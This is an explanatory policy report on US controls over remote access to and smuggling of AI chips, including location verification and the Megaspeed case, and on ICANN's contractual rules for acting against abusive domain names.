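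Rentals are different because the Chinese customer never owns or receives the chips. Wiley Rein conclude that US export controls did not prevent data centres from renting them out this way before November 2026. Morrison Foerster call the new rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable". Both firms advise companies that would benefit from this reading, but the history supports them. BIS had taken the same view for years, and the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 because many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover remote access.

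This doesn't make every earlier arrangement lawful. For example, if a company lied about who was buying the chips, the original export could still have been illegal, regardless of the law on renting them. But the May 2026 guidance allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using chips they already had "until further notice", provided they otherwise followed the regulations. An operator that relied on this assurance has reason to object if BIS now treats its earlier rentals as violations.

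### Arguments about the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security argues in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that companies should not be able to avoid the limits on physical shipments by using data centres in other countries. The dangers listed in the rule include better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. If the controls on sales are worthwhile, an exception for rentals is hard to defend, because a rented chip trains a model just as well as a purchased one.

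However, US policy on sales has become less strict. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider, case by case, applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to customers in China itself. The H200 has roughly the same TPP as the H100. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that these sales create ambiguity and give Chinese developers more high-end chips. Requiring a licence for rentals at least lets the government judge rentals and sales together, but the benefit of blocking either depends on how freely it approves the other.

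Businesses object mainly to the cost and the uncertainty. Before the rule appeared, Wang (2026) expected in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* that such limits would create more compliance work for cloud companies in Southeast Asia. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls Balancing National Security and AI Innovation* argues that restrictions on remote access would probably also hold back AI development in the United States, though it was discussing proposed laws rather than this rule.

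Companies also had no formal opportunity to comment before the rule took effect, because BIS issued it as an "interim final" rule, which bypasses much of the usual process (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). They can comment until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster recommends that their comments address the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

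Enforcement may be the bigger problem. BIS has to rely largely on records that foreign companies keep about their own customers, and a Chinese buyer can conceal its identity by using a shell company or a local partner. Relations within the US government could also make enforcement harder, because the Commerce Department must enforce a rule it did not design. BIS, which is part of that department, says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed it to issue the text. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations quoted by Stan had never seen this happen before. The week before, the treasury secretary had criticised the Commerce Department for acting too slowly against Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

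### The bill in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on January 12, 2026, would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled technology through the internet or the cloud, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The November rule regulates that use only indirectly, by controlling the export or transfer of the chips. It appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas, because those chips have never left the United States.

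The bill could also close that gap, and the Institute for Security and Technology expects it to require more customer checks. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, Wise (2026) advises companies to prepare to verify foreign users and document individual transactions. The Senate has its own version, S. 3519, but the bill had not become law when BIS issued its rule. Senators have also proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China, and pressing allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

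## Chip makers: vetting buyers and tracking where chips go

An advanced AI chip usually passes through several companies before anyone trains a model on it. Nvidia or another company designs the chip, and a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, manufactures it. Server makers build the chips into computers, which they sell to data centres directly or through distributors. Under US export controls, every company in this chain has checks to make, but each knows its own customers much better than the buyers those customers sell to.

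### What each company has to check

| Company | Example | What it checks | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Nvidia | Its direct buyers, and the final users as far as it knows them | Resales several steps later |
| Foundry | TSMC | Who designed the chip, and whether it is an AI chip | A designer acting for someone else |
| Server maker | Super Micro | The buyer, the destination and the intended use | A buyer ordering for a hidden customer |
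| Distributor | A regional reseller | The next buyer and the delivery address | Servers that move on after delivery |
| Data centre | A local cloud company | Who uses the chips, and whether they are still there | Its customers' own customers |

Much of this work resembles the customer checks proposed for cloud companies, though some warning signs differ. An order for thousands of servers from a new company with no known AI business should prompt questions, as should a delivery address that belongs to a freight company.

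Ansari points out that export controls depend on someone being able to confirm how a buyer uses a chip after the sale and to detect resale through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar point to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. Asked about companies that rent out Nvidia's chips, he said it was hard to know the final users because "they're not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

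Nvidia has some power even over companies that buy its chips from resellers. Few AI companies can do without its chips, so it could make regular inventories and access for auditors a condition of every sale and resale.

### Foundries and the presumption about AI chips

A foundry's main risk is making AI chips for a banned designer that hides behind another company. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made component in an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company that US rules barred TSMC from supplying. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose order appeared to match the component. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

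In January 2025 BIS shifted the burden of proof to the foundries. It presumes that any logic chip made with 16-nanometre technology or finer is a controlled AI chip intended for data centres. A foundry can overcome this presumption in three ways:

- **A trusted designer.** BIS has approved the designer, or the designer meets conditions that include giving the foundry information about itself to pass on to BIS.
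- **A count by the foundry.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **A count by a packaging company.** A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the same thing.

Otherwise the foundry must treat the chip as an AI chip and get a licence wherever the rules for AI chips require one. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, while many phone and car chips fall below the limit. The transistor count applies to the finished package because a designer could order several small pieces of silicon and have another company join them into one powerful processor.

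Checking a chip's transistors is one of the more reliable safeguards in the supply chain because they are much easier to verify than a buyer's intentions. However, it can't stop someone from smuggling a chip out of Malaysia after TSMC has lawfully made it for Nvidia.

### How many chips reach China illegally

In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to infer the total from court cases, market reports and traders' claims.

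Criminal cases give a rough minimum for the scale of chip smuggling. The Department of Justice (2026) said in November that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations since President Trump returned to office, over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. One case alone involves servers worth $2.5 billion (Viviani, 2026, *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case*). If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, that would be about 60,000 chips, though they may not all have reached China.

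Huang no longer disputes that Nvidia's chips are smuggled. He told the senators that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the chips, and that this happened further down the supply chain.

### Inspections and attestations

Location verification means confirming where an exported chip is. The simplest method is to send an inspector to the data centre to compare serial numbers with the sales records and ask about any missing chips. This needs no new technology, but visits are expensive and each one shows only where the chips were that day.

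Inspectors can also be fooled. In an indictment announced on December 8, 2026, US prosecutors allege that smugglers shipped the real servers to China and then used replicas to pass US inspections, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Surprise visits would make this harder, as would turning on the machines and testing the chips instead of counting boxes.

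One form of attestation is a company's written statement that its chips are where it said they would be. This costs almost nothing, and prosecutors can use the statement later if it is false, but it relies on suspected smugglers to report on themselves.

A chip can also provide a cryptographic attestation. Recent Nvidia chips contain a secret key that can sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a signature came from that chip. An empty replica would fail this test. But the signature doesn't show where the chip is, so a verifier also needs an inspector in the room or a way to measure the distance to the chip.

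### Locating a chip by timing its reply

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a random number, and the chip's signed reply arrives 20 milliseconds later. The signal had to travel out and back, so the one-way journey took at most 10 milliseconds:

20 ms ÷ 2 × 200 km per ms = 2,000 km

The chip is therefore no more than 2,000 km from the server. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run straight and the network equipment and the chip add delays. If those delays took up 4 of the 20 milliseconds, the limit would be 1,600 km. But a cautious verifier won't subtract them without good evidence, since a smuggler might have faster equipment.

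Shenzhen, a Chinese technology centre, is about 2,600 km from Singapore:

| Round trip | Farthest possible distance | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 500 km | No |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | No |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Yes |

A 20-millisecond reply doesn't rule out China, because a circle with a 2,000 km radius around Singapore just reaches the southern tip of Hainan island. A server closer to the declared site would give a tighter limit. With servers in several places, the chip would have to be where their circles overlap.

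Extra delay makes a chip seem farther away than it is and cannot make it seem nearer. A busy network can make an honest owner look suspicious, so verifiers should repeat the test and use the fastest reply. A smuggler who adds delay on purpose only makes it harder to prove that the chip is where it should be.

Relays are a more serious threat. A smuggler could place a computer in Malaysia that receives the server's message and forwards it to a chip in Shenzhen. Forwarding alone fails because the signal still has to travel to Shenzhen and back. But if the smuggler has extracted the chip's secret key, the relay works because the computer in Malaysia can sign the reply itself. The timing method's security therefore depends on how well the chip protects its key.

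Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, faster than signals in cable, so a smuggler with a private radio link could be almost 3,000 km away and still reply within 20 milliseconds. Building such a link from Shenzhen to Singapore would be difficult and conspicuous, but the risk is another reason to put servers close to the declared sites.

Tests on ordinary internet computers support part of this reasoning. Phillipa Gill and colleagues found in 2010 that people who forged a location by adding delays had to trade accuracy against the risk of detection. Location methods that also used the network's layout did worse, because they gave the attacker more to manipulate. The tests did not involve AI chips or owners with billions of dollars at stake, so they are better evidence for the principle than for how a worldwide system would perform.

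The method also requires the chip to respond. A chip on an isolated network in China would not respond, but neither would an unused chip in a Singapore warehouse. A missing response therefore justifies an inspection but is poor evidence of smuggling.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Customers can use it to track how their chips are performing at different data centres, which could also indicate the country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia said that the software was optional, that customers would install it themselves, and that it could not control or switch off a chip. Reuters reported that the location feature would locate a chip using the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers.

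At first Nvidia would not discuss whether the software could prevent smuggling. By the Senate hearing a year later, Huang was describing it as a technology "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". He also said some customers and countries might not accept it.

Smugglers have no reason to install Fleet Intelligence, since the tracking software is optional. It could still help an honest data centre prove that it has kept its chips, leaving inspectors fewer sites to visit. To expose dishonest data centres, Nvidia or a government would have to require the software and act when a chip stopped reporting.

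### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location verification for exported AI chips. The Commerce Department would choose the method, and the main options are inspections, company attestations and timed signals. Under the strictest option, a chip would signal its location when it came online.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the original bill with the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026:

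| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Companies must report failed checks and tampering to BIS | Rule due in 180 days | Rule due in 1 year |
| Commerce must assess stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms | Compulsory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

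If the March version became law in December 2026, the basic mechanisms might not be required until December 2027, and stronger ones might not be required until late 2030. These are the latest permitted dates, so the department could act sooner. Rehman, who has no legal training, suspects that industry pressure caused the delays.

Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random. An owner who knows the date can move or replace equipment beforehand. The allegation about replica servers supports this objection. The March version would allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, so an inspector might have no central list to check against.

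Congress had not enacted the bill as of December 9, 2026, but was close to doing so. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on December 8. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that the text includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills on exports of chips and chipmaking machines, and cites Bloomberg's expectation that Congress would pass the controls within days. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), the defence bill still had to go through the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers. Negotiators may have changed the March deadlines.

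### Whether the industry can do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical questions in private with "yeah, of course we can do this".

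Foster, who wants the bill to pass, says Nvidia never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. But Nvidia was already offering software that could indicate which country a chip was in three months before the association's statement, which makes the association's position harder to defend.

The two accounts may both be true. Nvidia may be able to locate its newest chips on a cooperative customer's network, even if a smaller chip designer lacks the necessary keys and servers and no company can promise to find a chip that its owner keeps offline. The bill would still be feasible, because the Commerce Department could start with inspections. The industry's stronger argument is that a system that works in a demonstration may produce too many false alarms across millions of chips.

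### Megaspeed as a test of self-policing

Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, is the best-documented test of whether chip makers catch diversion themselves. According to an official timeline that the Department of Justice and the Commerce Department gave in November 2026, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American agents and Singaporean police also visited Megaspeed that month and interviewed its chief executive.

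On this timeline, Nvidia cut Megaspeed off only after investigators had asked about it. Huang says it did so because Megaspeed would not open some boxes, which suggests that Nvidia's checks can work once someone looks closely. But Nvidia had not vetted Megaspeed very thoroughly, since Huang also told the senators that it was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about from recent news reports.

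The US government's handling of its Megaspeed inquiry is in dispute. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that the inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer contacted the investigators. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) gives more detail, based largely on unnamed officials. Nvidia's general counsel wrote to BIS staff in August 2025, and they declined to meet. Commerce later paused its work at the request of the Justice Department, which was running a criminal investigation. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", and the order of events doesn't establish that the lawyer's message caused the pause.

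Prosecutors had announced no charges over Megaspeed by December 1. A week later, the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese national, for allegedly conspiring with two men whom prosecutors had first charged in March, including Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw. Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers, hid the real buyers behind his own companies and arranged shipment to China. They say that some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military.

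No court has yet tested these accusations, and Liaw is awaiting trial. The three men are the only defendants, so Megaspeed faces no public charge. The indictment does not accuse Nvidia or Huang of direct involvement, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). A Justice Department official had told Newsweek days earlier that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by either.

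If the allegations are true, the case would show that a chip designer's checks on its direct buyers achieve little when someone at a server maker is part of the scheme, and that an inspection can fail even after the government has become suspicious.

Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom some US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. The relationship bears on compliance because Nvidia had to vet Megaspeed as a customer, and Huang was personally close to someone who had helped run Megaspeed. He has testified that the relationship continued after Nvidia stopped sales to Megaspeed. He also testified that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. That leaves open whether Nvidia should have suspected more, which matters because US export law defines knowledge broadly.

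Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on November 23. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the board's chair had said days earlier that it did not intend to. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that President Trump had called for Huang's return the day before he was reinstated, and also wanted Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of export compliance.

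Nvidia has meanwhile created a board committee, made up only of independent directors, to supervise export compliance and national security risks. A separate group of independent directors is investigating whether a foreign intelligence service targeted Huang, and Nvidia is looking for its first chief compliance officer, who will report to a board committee. Telecompaper's *Nvidia sets up new National Security, Export Control Oversight Committee* adds that the existing compliance teams would report both to the new committee and to the interim chief executive. Huang has since returned as chief executive, so the committee's independence will depend partly on whether those teams can go to it without going through him.

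### The dispute over back doors

Nvidia has publicly opposed building government controls into its chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that a back door (a hidden way into a chip) or a remote off-switch would create a weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 and would have kept spare keys to. Researchers soon found flaws in it, and few people wanted to buy it.

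Foreign customers might also stop trusting American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and the regulator published no technical evidence of them. China also wants its companies to buy domestic chips, so it is hard to tell how much the summons reflected a real fear. But a buyer in Brazil or Indonesia could have the same worry without that motive.

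Supporters of location checks reply that the checks require much less than a back door. The chip signs a random number and a server times the answer. Neither step lets anyone read the customer's data or stop the customer's work, and outside experts could inspect the software to confirm this. Nvidia's chips already sign messages so customers can check that their hardware is genuine. The reply is convincing for a narrow location check, though any extra software that communicates with outside systems needs careful security.

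It is less convincing about what might come next. Foster intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and a check before the chip could connect. That would be close to the off-switch Reber warned about. One design that Ansari reviews would put 10,000 small security blocks on a chip, each able to disable essential functions unless it received a valid licence. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of an H100's total. The blocks would take up little space, but they would be spread across the chip with no single protective barrier around them.

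Ansari argues that chip controls don't have to be unbreakable, as long as tampering leaves evidence. That standard seems adequate for a location check, because an inspector can visit the site if a key is damaged or a reply is missing. An off-switch is riskier, since an attacker who found a flaw could shut down a hospital's or a bank's chips before anyone examined the evidence.

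## Domain name registries and registrars: acting against abusive names

A registry or registrar can suspend a domain name, which cuts off the website and email that depend on it. Since April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required both to act against DNS abuse, which covers phishing, malware, botnets, pharming (secretly redirecting people to fake sites), and spam that delivers any of these.

### A chain of contracts

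ICANN signs a contract with the registry for each generic ending, such as .com or .org, and an accreditation agreement with every registrar. Registrars sign up customers, known as name holders, on terms that allow the registrar to suspend a name. Some registrars sell through resellers but remain responsible to ICANN for what the resellers do.

This chain of contracts applies even where national law is hard to enforce. Suppose a criminal buys a .com name from a registrar in Singapore and uses it to imitate a Brazilian bank. Brazilian police have no direct authority over the registrar and would normally need help from Singapore. But the registrar has promised ICANN to act against phishing wherever the victims live, and it can't sell .com names without ICANN's accreditation.

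Every accredited registrar works under the same agreement. According to EuroDNS's *ICANN 85 Mumbai*, a registrar's account of ICANN's March 2026 meeting, this makes registrars an obvious target for anyone hoping to reduce online abuse. The agreement doesn't cover country endings such as .de or .br, whose registries set their own rules.

### How governments take part

Governments advise ICANN through its Governmental Advisory Committee. ICANN's board must consider the advice but can reject it, and the committee can't order a registrar to suspend a name. ICANN can also refuse a single government's request, as it did in 2022 when Ukraine asked it to disconnect Russia's domains.

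Registries and registrars take on new duties either through contract changes they negotiate with ICANN or through policies developed by the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO). The GNSO includes registries, registrars, businesses and civil society groups, and its policies bind registries and registrars once its council and ICANN's board approve them.

GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for the June 2026 meeting, suggests that the committee's advice has had mixed results. In June 2025 the committee advised the board to urge the GNSO to prepare narrow policy work on DNS abuse, and that December the GNSO's council voted to start two projects. The committee had also endorsed many of the draft recommendations from an earlier security review, but in September 2023 the board rejected six of the review's seven outstanding recommendations on DNS abuse.

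Registries and registrars voted on the 2024 contract changes after negotiations, a say that few industries have over their own rules. In the vote, 80% of registries' votes and 94% of registrars' were in favour. The companies had a reason to agree, because governments might otherwise write stricter rules. In CircleID's *Looking Ahead*, Michaela Nakayama Shapiro of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 notes that EU financial laws have provided for domain takedowns since the bloc's rules on crypto-assets took effect in December 2024.

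### One phishing report, from complaint to suspension

When a bank tells a registrar that a .com address hosts a copy of the bank's login page, the registrar has to act only if it has "actionable evidence". GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026) repeats ICANN's definition, which requires the registrar to have enough information readily available to reasonably decide that someone is using the name for DNS abuse. The exact web address, a screenshot and the email that sent victims to the page would probably be enough, but a bare statement that the name looks suspicious would not. The registrar can also find the evidence itself.

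The registrar needs to work out whether a criminal registered the domain name or hacked someone else's site. If a criminal registered it for phishing, the registrar can suspend it with little risk to anyone else. But if the phishing page is hidden on a small shop's website, suspension also takes the shop's site offline. The registrar could instead alert the shop and its hosting company, which can delete the page.

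The contract allows this choice. *DNS Abuse Mitigation PDP* (2026), a presentation by ICANN's Non-Commercial Stakeholder Group, quotes the clause, which requires action "reasonably necessary to stop, or otherwise disrupt" the abuse. The registrar must consider the cause and severity of the harm and the possibility of collateral damage.

A registrar must also act "promptly", which ICANN says means within a reasonable time and without unreasonable delay. ICANN sets no number of hours or days because, it says, any single deadline would be too long for some cases and too short for others. This flexibility is sensible for a hacked hospital website, but it makes a slow registrar harder to discipline. Even so, a registrar can usually act faster than a court. In ICANN's June panel discussion *Current and Coming Impact of Artificial Intelligence on DNS Abuse* (2026), Gabriel Andrews of the FBI said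 he needed about 30 days on average to get an order to seize a name.

Suspending a domain name disables the whole website, along with any email and apps that use the name. EuroDNS stresses that a registrar can't remove one phishing page and leave the rest of a site running, because it controls only the name. Shapiro gives the example of a dispute over one New York Times article, which a registrar could block only by blocking the whole newspaper. A disputed article isn't DNS abuse under ICANN's definition, and civil society groups want to keep that definition narrow partly to prevent such overblocking.

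If the registrar ignores the report, the bank can turn to the registry, which must either pass the evidence to the registrar or act itself. The bank can also complain to ICANN. In October 2026, ICANN's compliance staff reported that they had an open case against a registrar that was too slow to stop abuse, according to Domain Brief's *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen*.

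### Why attackers choose certain registrars

Criminals tend to choose registrars where registering a domain name is cheap and easy to automate. The best evidence comes from INFERMAL, a study that ICANN funded and published in November 2024. The researchers collected names that criminals had registered, recorded 73 features of what registrars offered and required, and used a regression to estimate how each feature related to the number of malicious names.

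| Feature | Malicious registrations |
|---|---|
| Each dollar off the price | 49% more |
| Free extras such as web hosting | 88% more |
| An API for registering names or opening accounts | 401% more |
| Checks on the customer before purchase | 70% fewer |

An API lets a customer's software order names automatically, so one person can register hundreds in minutes. Domain Brief's *CENTR wirbt bei ICANN für eine risikobasierte Prüfung der Domaininhaber* reports the last figure, which comes from CENTR, the association of European country registries. CENTR adds that INFERMAL's researchers warned against basing rules on this result alone.

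The warning is fair, because a regression shows that two things occur together, not that one causes the other. Registrars that check their customers may also charge more or watch for abuse more closely. If every registrar ran the same checks, criminals would have more reason to learn how to pass them.

The NetBeacon Institute, part of the non-profit that runs .org, measures abuse monthly, counting each domain name once, however many fake pages it leads to. Its phishing figures peaked in March 2025. Criminals had registered most of that month's names themselves, and more than half came through a single registrar accreditation. One careless or unlucky registrar can therefore change the worldwide total, and a rule that improved the average registrar might reduce abuse less than firm action against one or two.

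### What complaint counts can and can't show

The data ICANN publishes on its own enforcement now cover August 2025 to July 2026. CADE's *ICANN updates data on DNS abuse enforcement* explains that the new version separates allegations from complaints that ICANN's staff consider actionable. It also separates names registered for abuse from hacked ones.

Allegations can rise much faster than actionable complaints. If allegations doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 in a year while actionable complaints rose from 400 to 440, nearly all the growth would be in weak or misdirected reports, and a single security company filing more reports could account for the other 40. CADE concludes that the data can't show whether enforcement has become more effective or ICANN is simply receiving more reports.

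ICANN's board has also said that the compliance team sees only the abuse in its own cases, not the whole market. A registrar may never appear in the data because it suspends every phishing name within an hour, or because victims don't know they can complain to ICANN. To judge the 2024 changes, one would want to know the typical time from report to suspension and the abuse rate adjusted for each registrar's size, both of which NetBeacon measures.

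EuroDNS calls the early results encouraging and says registrars who used to ignore reports are now more engaged. The author helps lead the registrars' group on DNS abuse, so he is well placed to know, but he also has an interest in showing that the existing rules work.

### Checking a customer's other names

A registrar that suspends one phishing name currently has no duty to check the customer's other names. Campaigns often involve dozens or hundreds of names, according to GNSO's *Preliminary Issue Report on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2025), so a criminal can lose one and keep using the rest. EuroDNS says that if one account held phishing1.com, phishing2.org and 1phishing.icu, most registrars would already check all three.

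The GNSO's draft policy of August 2026 would oblige every registrar to do so:

1. **Trigger.** The registrar has actionable evidence that someone registered a name for DNS abuse. Hacked names don't count.
2. **Search.** It looks for linked names, for example in the same account, with the same contact details or naming pattern, or on the same servers. It needs to use only information it can reasonably get in its normal work.
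3. **Decision.** It considers whether the linked names are also being used for abuse. A link alone doesn't prove this, since unrelated customers can share a reseller or a privacy service.
4. **Action.** It deals with any abusive names under the existing contract.
5. **Records.** It keeps enough documentation to show ICANN that the check was reasonable.

The working group had to reconcile quite different wishes:

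| Group | What it wanted | What the draft provides |
|---|---|---|
| Registrars | No duty to prove that other names are innocent | Proof only that the check was reasonable |
| Governments | Quick adoption, and information-sharing between registrars | Checks within one registrar, with lawful sharing allowed |
| Business users | Compulsory checks with a time limit | Compulsory checks, carried out "promptly" |
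| Civil society | Signs of a coordinated campaign before a check begins | One abusive name is enough |

The business position comes from a March submission by the ICANN Business Constituency (2026). NCSG feared that registrars would use the checks for profiling and surveillance, and wanted the policy to rule out general audits of a customer's names. The draft doesn't require such audits but allows a broader review when the evidence justifies one. None of the groups opposed the trigger in the final count. The only formal objection came from the committee that represents individual internet users, and it concerned the guidance on safeguards and a planned review after two years.

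Criminals could avoid the checks by splitting their domain names among several registrars, much as an AI developer could split a training run among cloud providers. In October the governments suggested that registrars exchange information. This would help, but it would also spread customers' data and any mistakes to more registrars.

The signals may also become less useful. Samaneh Tajalizadehkhoob, who leads ICANN's security research, said on the June panel that attackers were already adapting to the ones her team had identified. EuroDNS doubts INFERMAL's use of simultaneous registration as a sign of common ownership, because some platforms submit unrelated customers' orders in batches.

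The policy is still a proposal. After a 40-day public comment period, the group planned to begin reviewing the responses at ICANN's October meeting in Bali, according to CADE's *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals*. The GNSO's council and ICANN's board must then approve a final version. In March, EuroDNS expected registrars to implement it by December 2027. The governments want it to apply before any of ICANN's planned new domain endings go live.

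### Slowing down bulk registration

The second project would limit new customers' access to the APIs used for bulk registration. NetBeacon proposed withholding these tools until a customer has established some trust, for instance by renewing names or avoiding complaints. A criminal could still buy names one at a time, but a large campaign would take longer to set up.

ICANN has been slow to address bulk registration. Its compliance department told the GNSO in 2023 that it didn't track the practice because the contracts had no rules on it. A GNSO team then decided that the subject wasn't ready for policy, partly because "bulk" had no clear definition. INFERMAL's findings helped revive the subject, but the GNSO has postponed the project until enough people are free from the work on associated names. EuroDNS warns that the same few volunteers would have to do both.

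Andrews suggested on the June panel that registrars could verify the identity of API customers only. Registrars have often told him that checking everyone would cost too much. His suggestion would concentrate the expense on the customers who can each do the most damage, as would the proposed checks on the largest AI computing customers.

### When a registrar gets it wrong

ICANN's contracts don't require registries or registrars to offer an appeal when they suspend a name for abuse. If a company suspends a shop's name by mistake, the shop has to rely on whatever complaints process the company offers, or go to court. The shop may not receive the registrar's explanation if its contact email address uses the suspended name.

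Associated-domain checks would make this gap more serious, since one wrong link could affect every name in an account. The working group assessed its own proposals and expected limited harm to human rights, because registrars would need evidence and have to act proportionately. But those safeguards mostly apply before a suspension, and the draft gives a name holder no new way to reverse one.

NetBeacon and ARTICLE 19 have both called for policy work on a way for name holders to challenge errors, and NCSG wants the GNSO's council to treat it as a priority. CENTR's minimum standard would be clear terms, transparent procedures and a right to object to any decision made without a public authority. CENTR reports that the registries and registrars under contract with ICANN see no need for a new duty. Criminals would presumably file appeals too, but a short deadline and a requirement to identify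 themselves would discourage many of them. The GNSO's council had made no decision on the subject by early November 2026.

### What AI has changed

AI had not caused a measurable surge in DNS abuse by June 2026. Tajalizadehkhoob told the ICANN panel that her team saw no particular increase in the total. Rowena Shoo of NetBeacon said that phishing had not risen sharply in its data either, and March 2025 was still the peak month. Tajalizadehkhoob did see a change in abuse of subdomains, the addresses that a service such as a website builder creates under its own domain name. Her team suspects the change is connected to the services that AI models recommend to developers.

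The totals don't show how much criminals use AI. Shoo described a campaign against the UK government that used many similar names, apparently generated by software. But criminals have sold ready-made phishing kits for years, and the names look the same whether attackers use AI or a kit. The number of names is also a poor measure of an attack's quality, because if AI makes fake pages more convincing, the same number of names could catch more victims.

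Andrews's clearest example of AI in use was a group that breaks into computers and sells the access to ransomware gangs. The group wanted old domain names that would rank well in search results, so it used language models to sort through names coming up for sale and pick those that suited the industry it was targeting. AI agents then bought the names through registrars' APIs, and the group also used AI to arrange hosting and build plausible websites. Anyone who clicked on one of these sites in search results risked infection. The scheme was old, but the investigator told Andrews that the group could now create far more sites, much faster.

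Andrews fears that criminals will soon automate every stage, so that an arrest no longer stops the crime, though he said he had not yet seen this. Limits on API access would address the stage where registrars have the most control, whether or not AI is involved.

Registrars and registries can use AI too, for example to collect evidence or interpret a page in another language. Some country registries already combine machine learning with human review to spot risky registrations. Shoo would keep a person involved in suspensions, because a confident mistake by an AI system could take a real bank offline.

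### Verifying name holders: ICANN and the EU

ICANN's contracts and the EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law from 2022, both require companies to keep accurate information about name holders. They differ in how they go about it:

| | ICANN's contracts | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Registrars that sell generic endings, worldwide | Registries and registrars that serve the EU, including country endings |
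| Main duty | Check the format of the data and confirm an email address or phone number | Keep accurate, complete data and have procedures to verify them |
| Deadline | Generally 15 days after registration | No single EU deadline |
| Enforcement | ICANN, up to loss of accreditation | National authorities, under each country's law |

Confirming an email address shows that someone can be reached, but not who they are. The EU encourages stronger methods, and a recommendation quoted in CircleID's *New EU WHOIS Verification Recommendations Take Center Stage* (2024) suggests electronic identification or a check against public records such as company registers. Because NIS2 is a directive, each member state writes its own version, so a registrar with customers across Europe may face several sets of rules. An opinion piece on an ICANN mailing list, *Statement on Registration Data Accuracy*, accepts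 that this could fragment the market but argues that ICANN has barely enforced its own accuracy policy.

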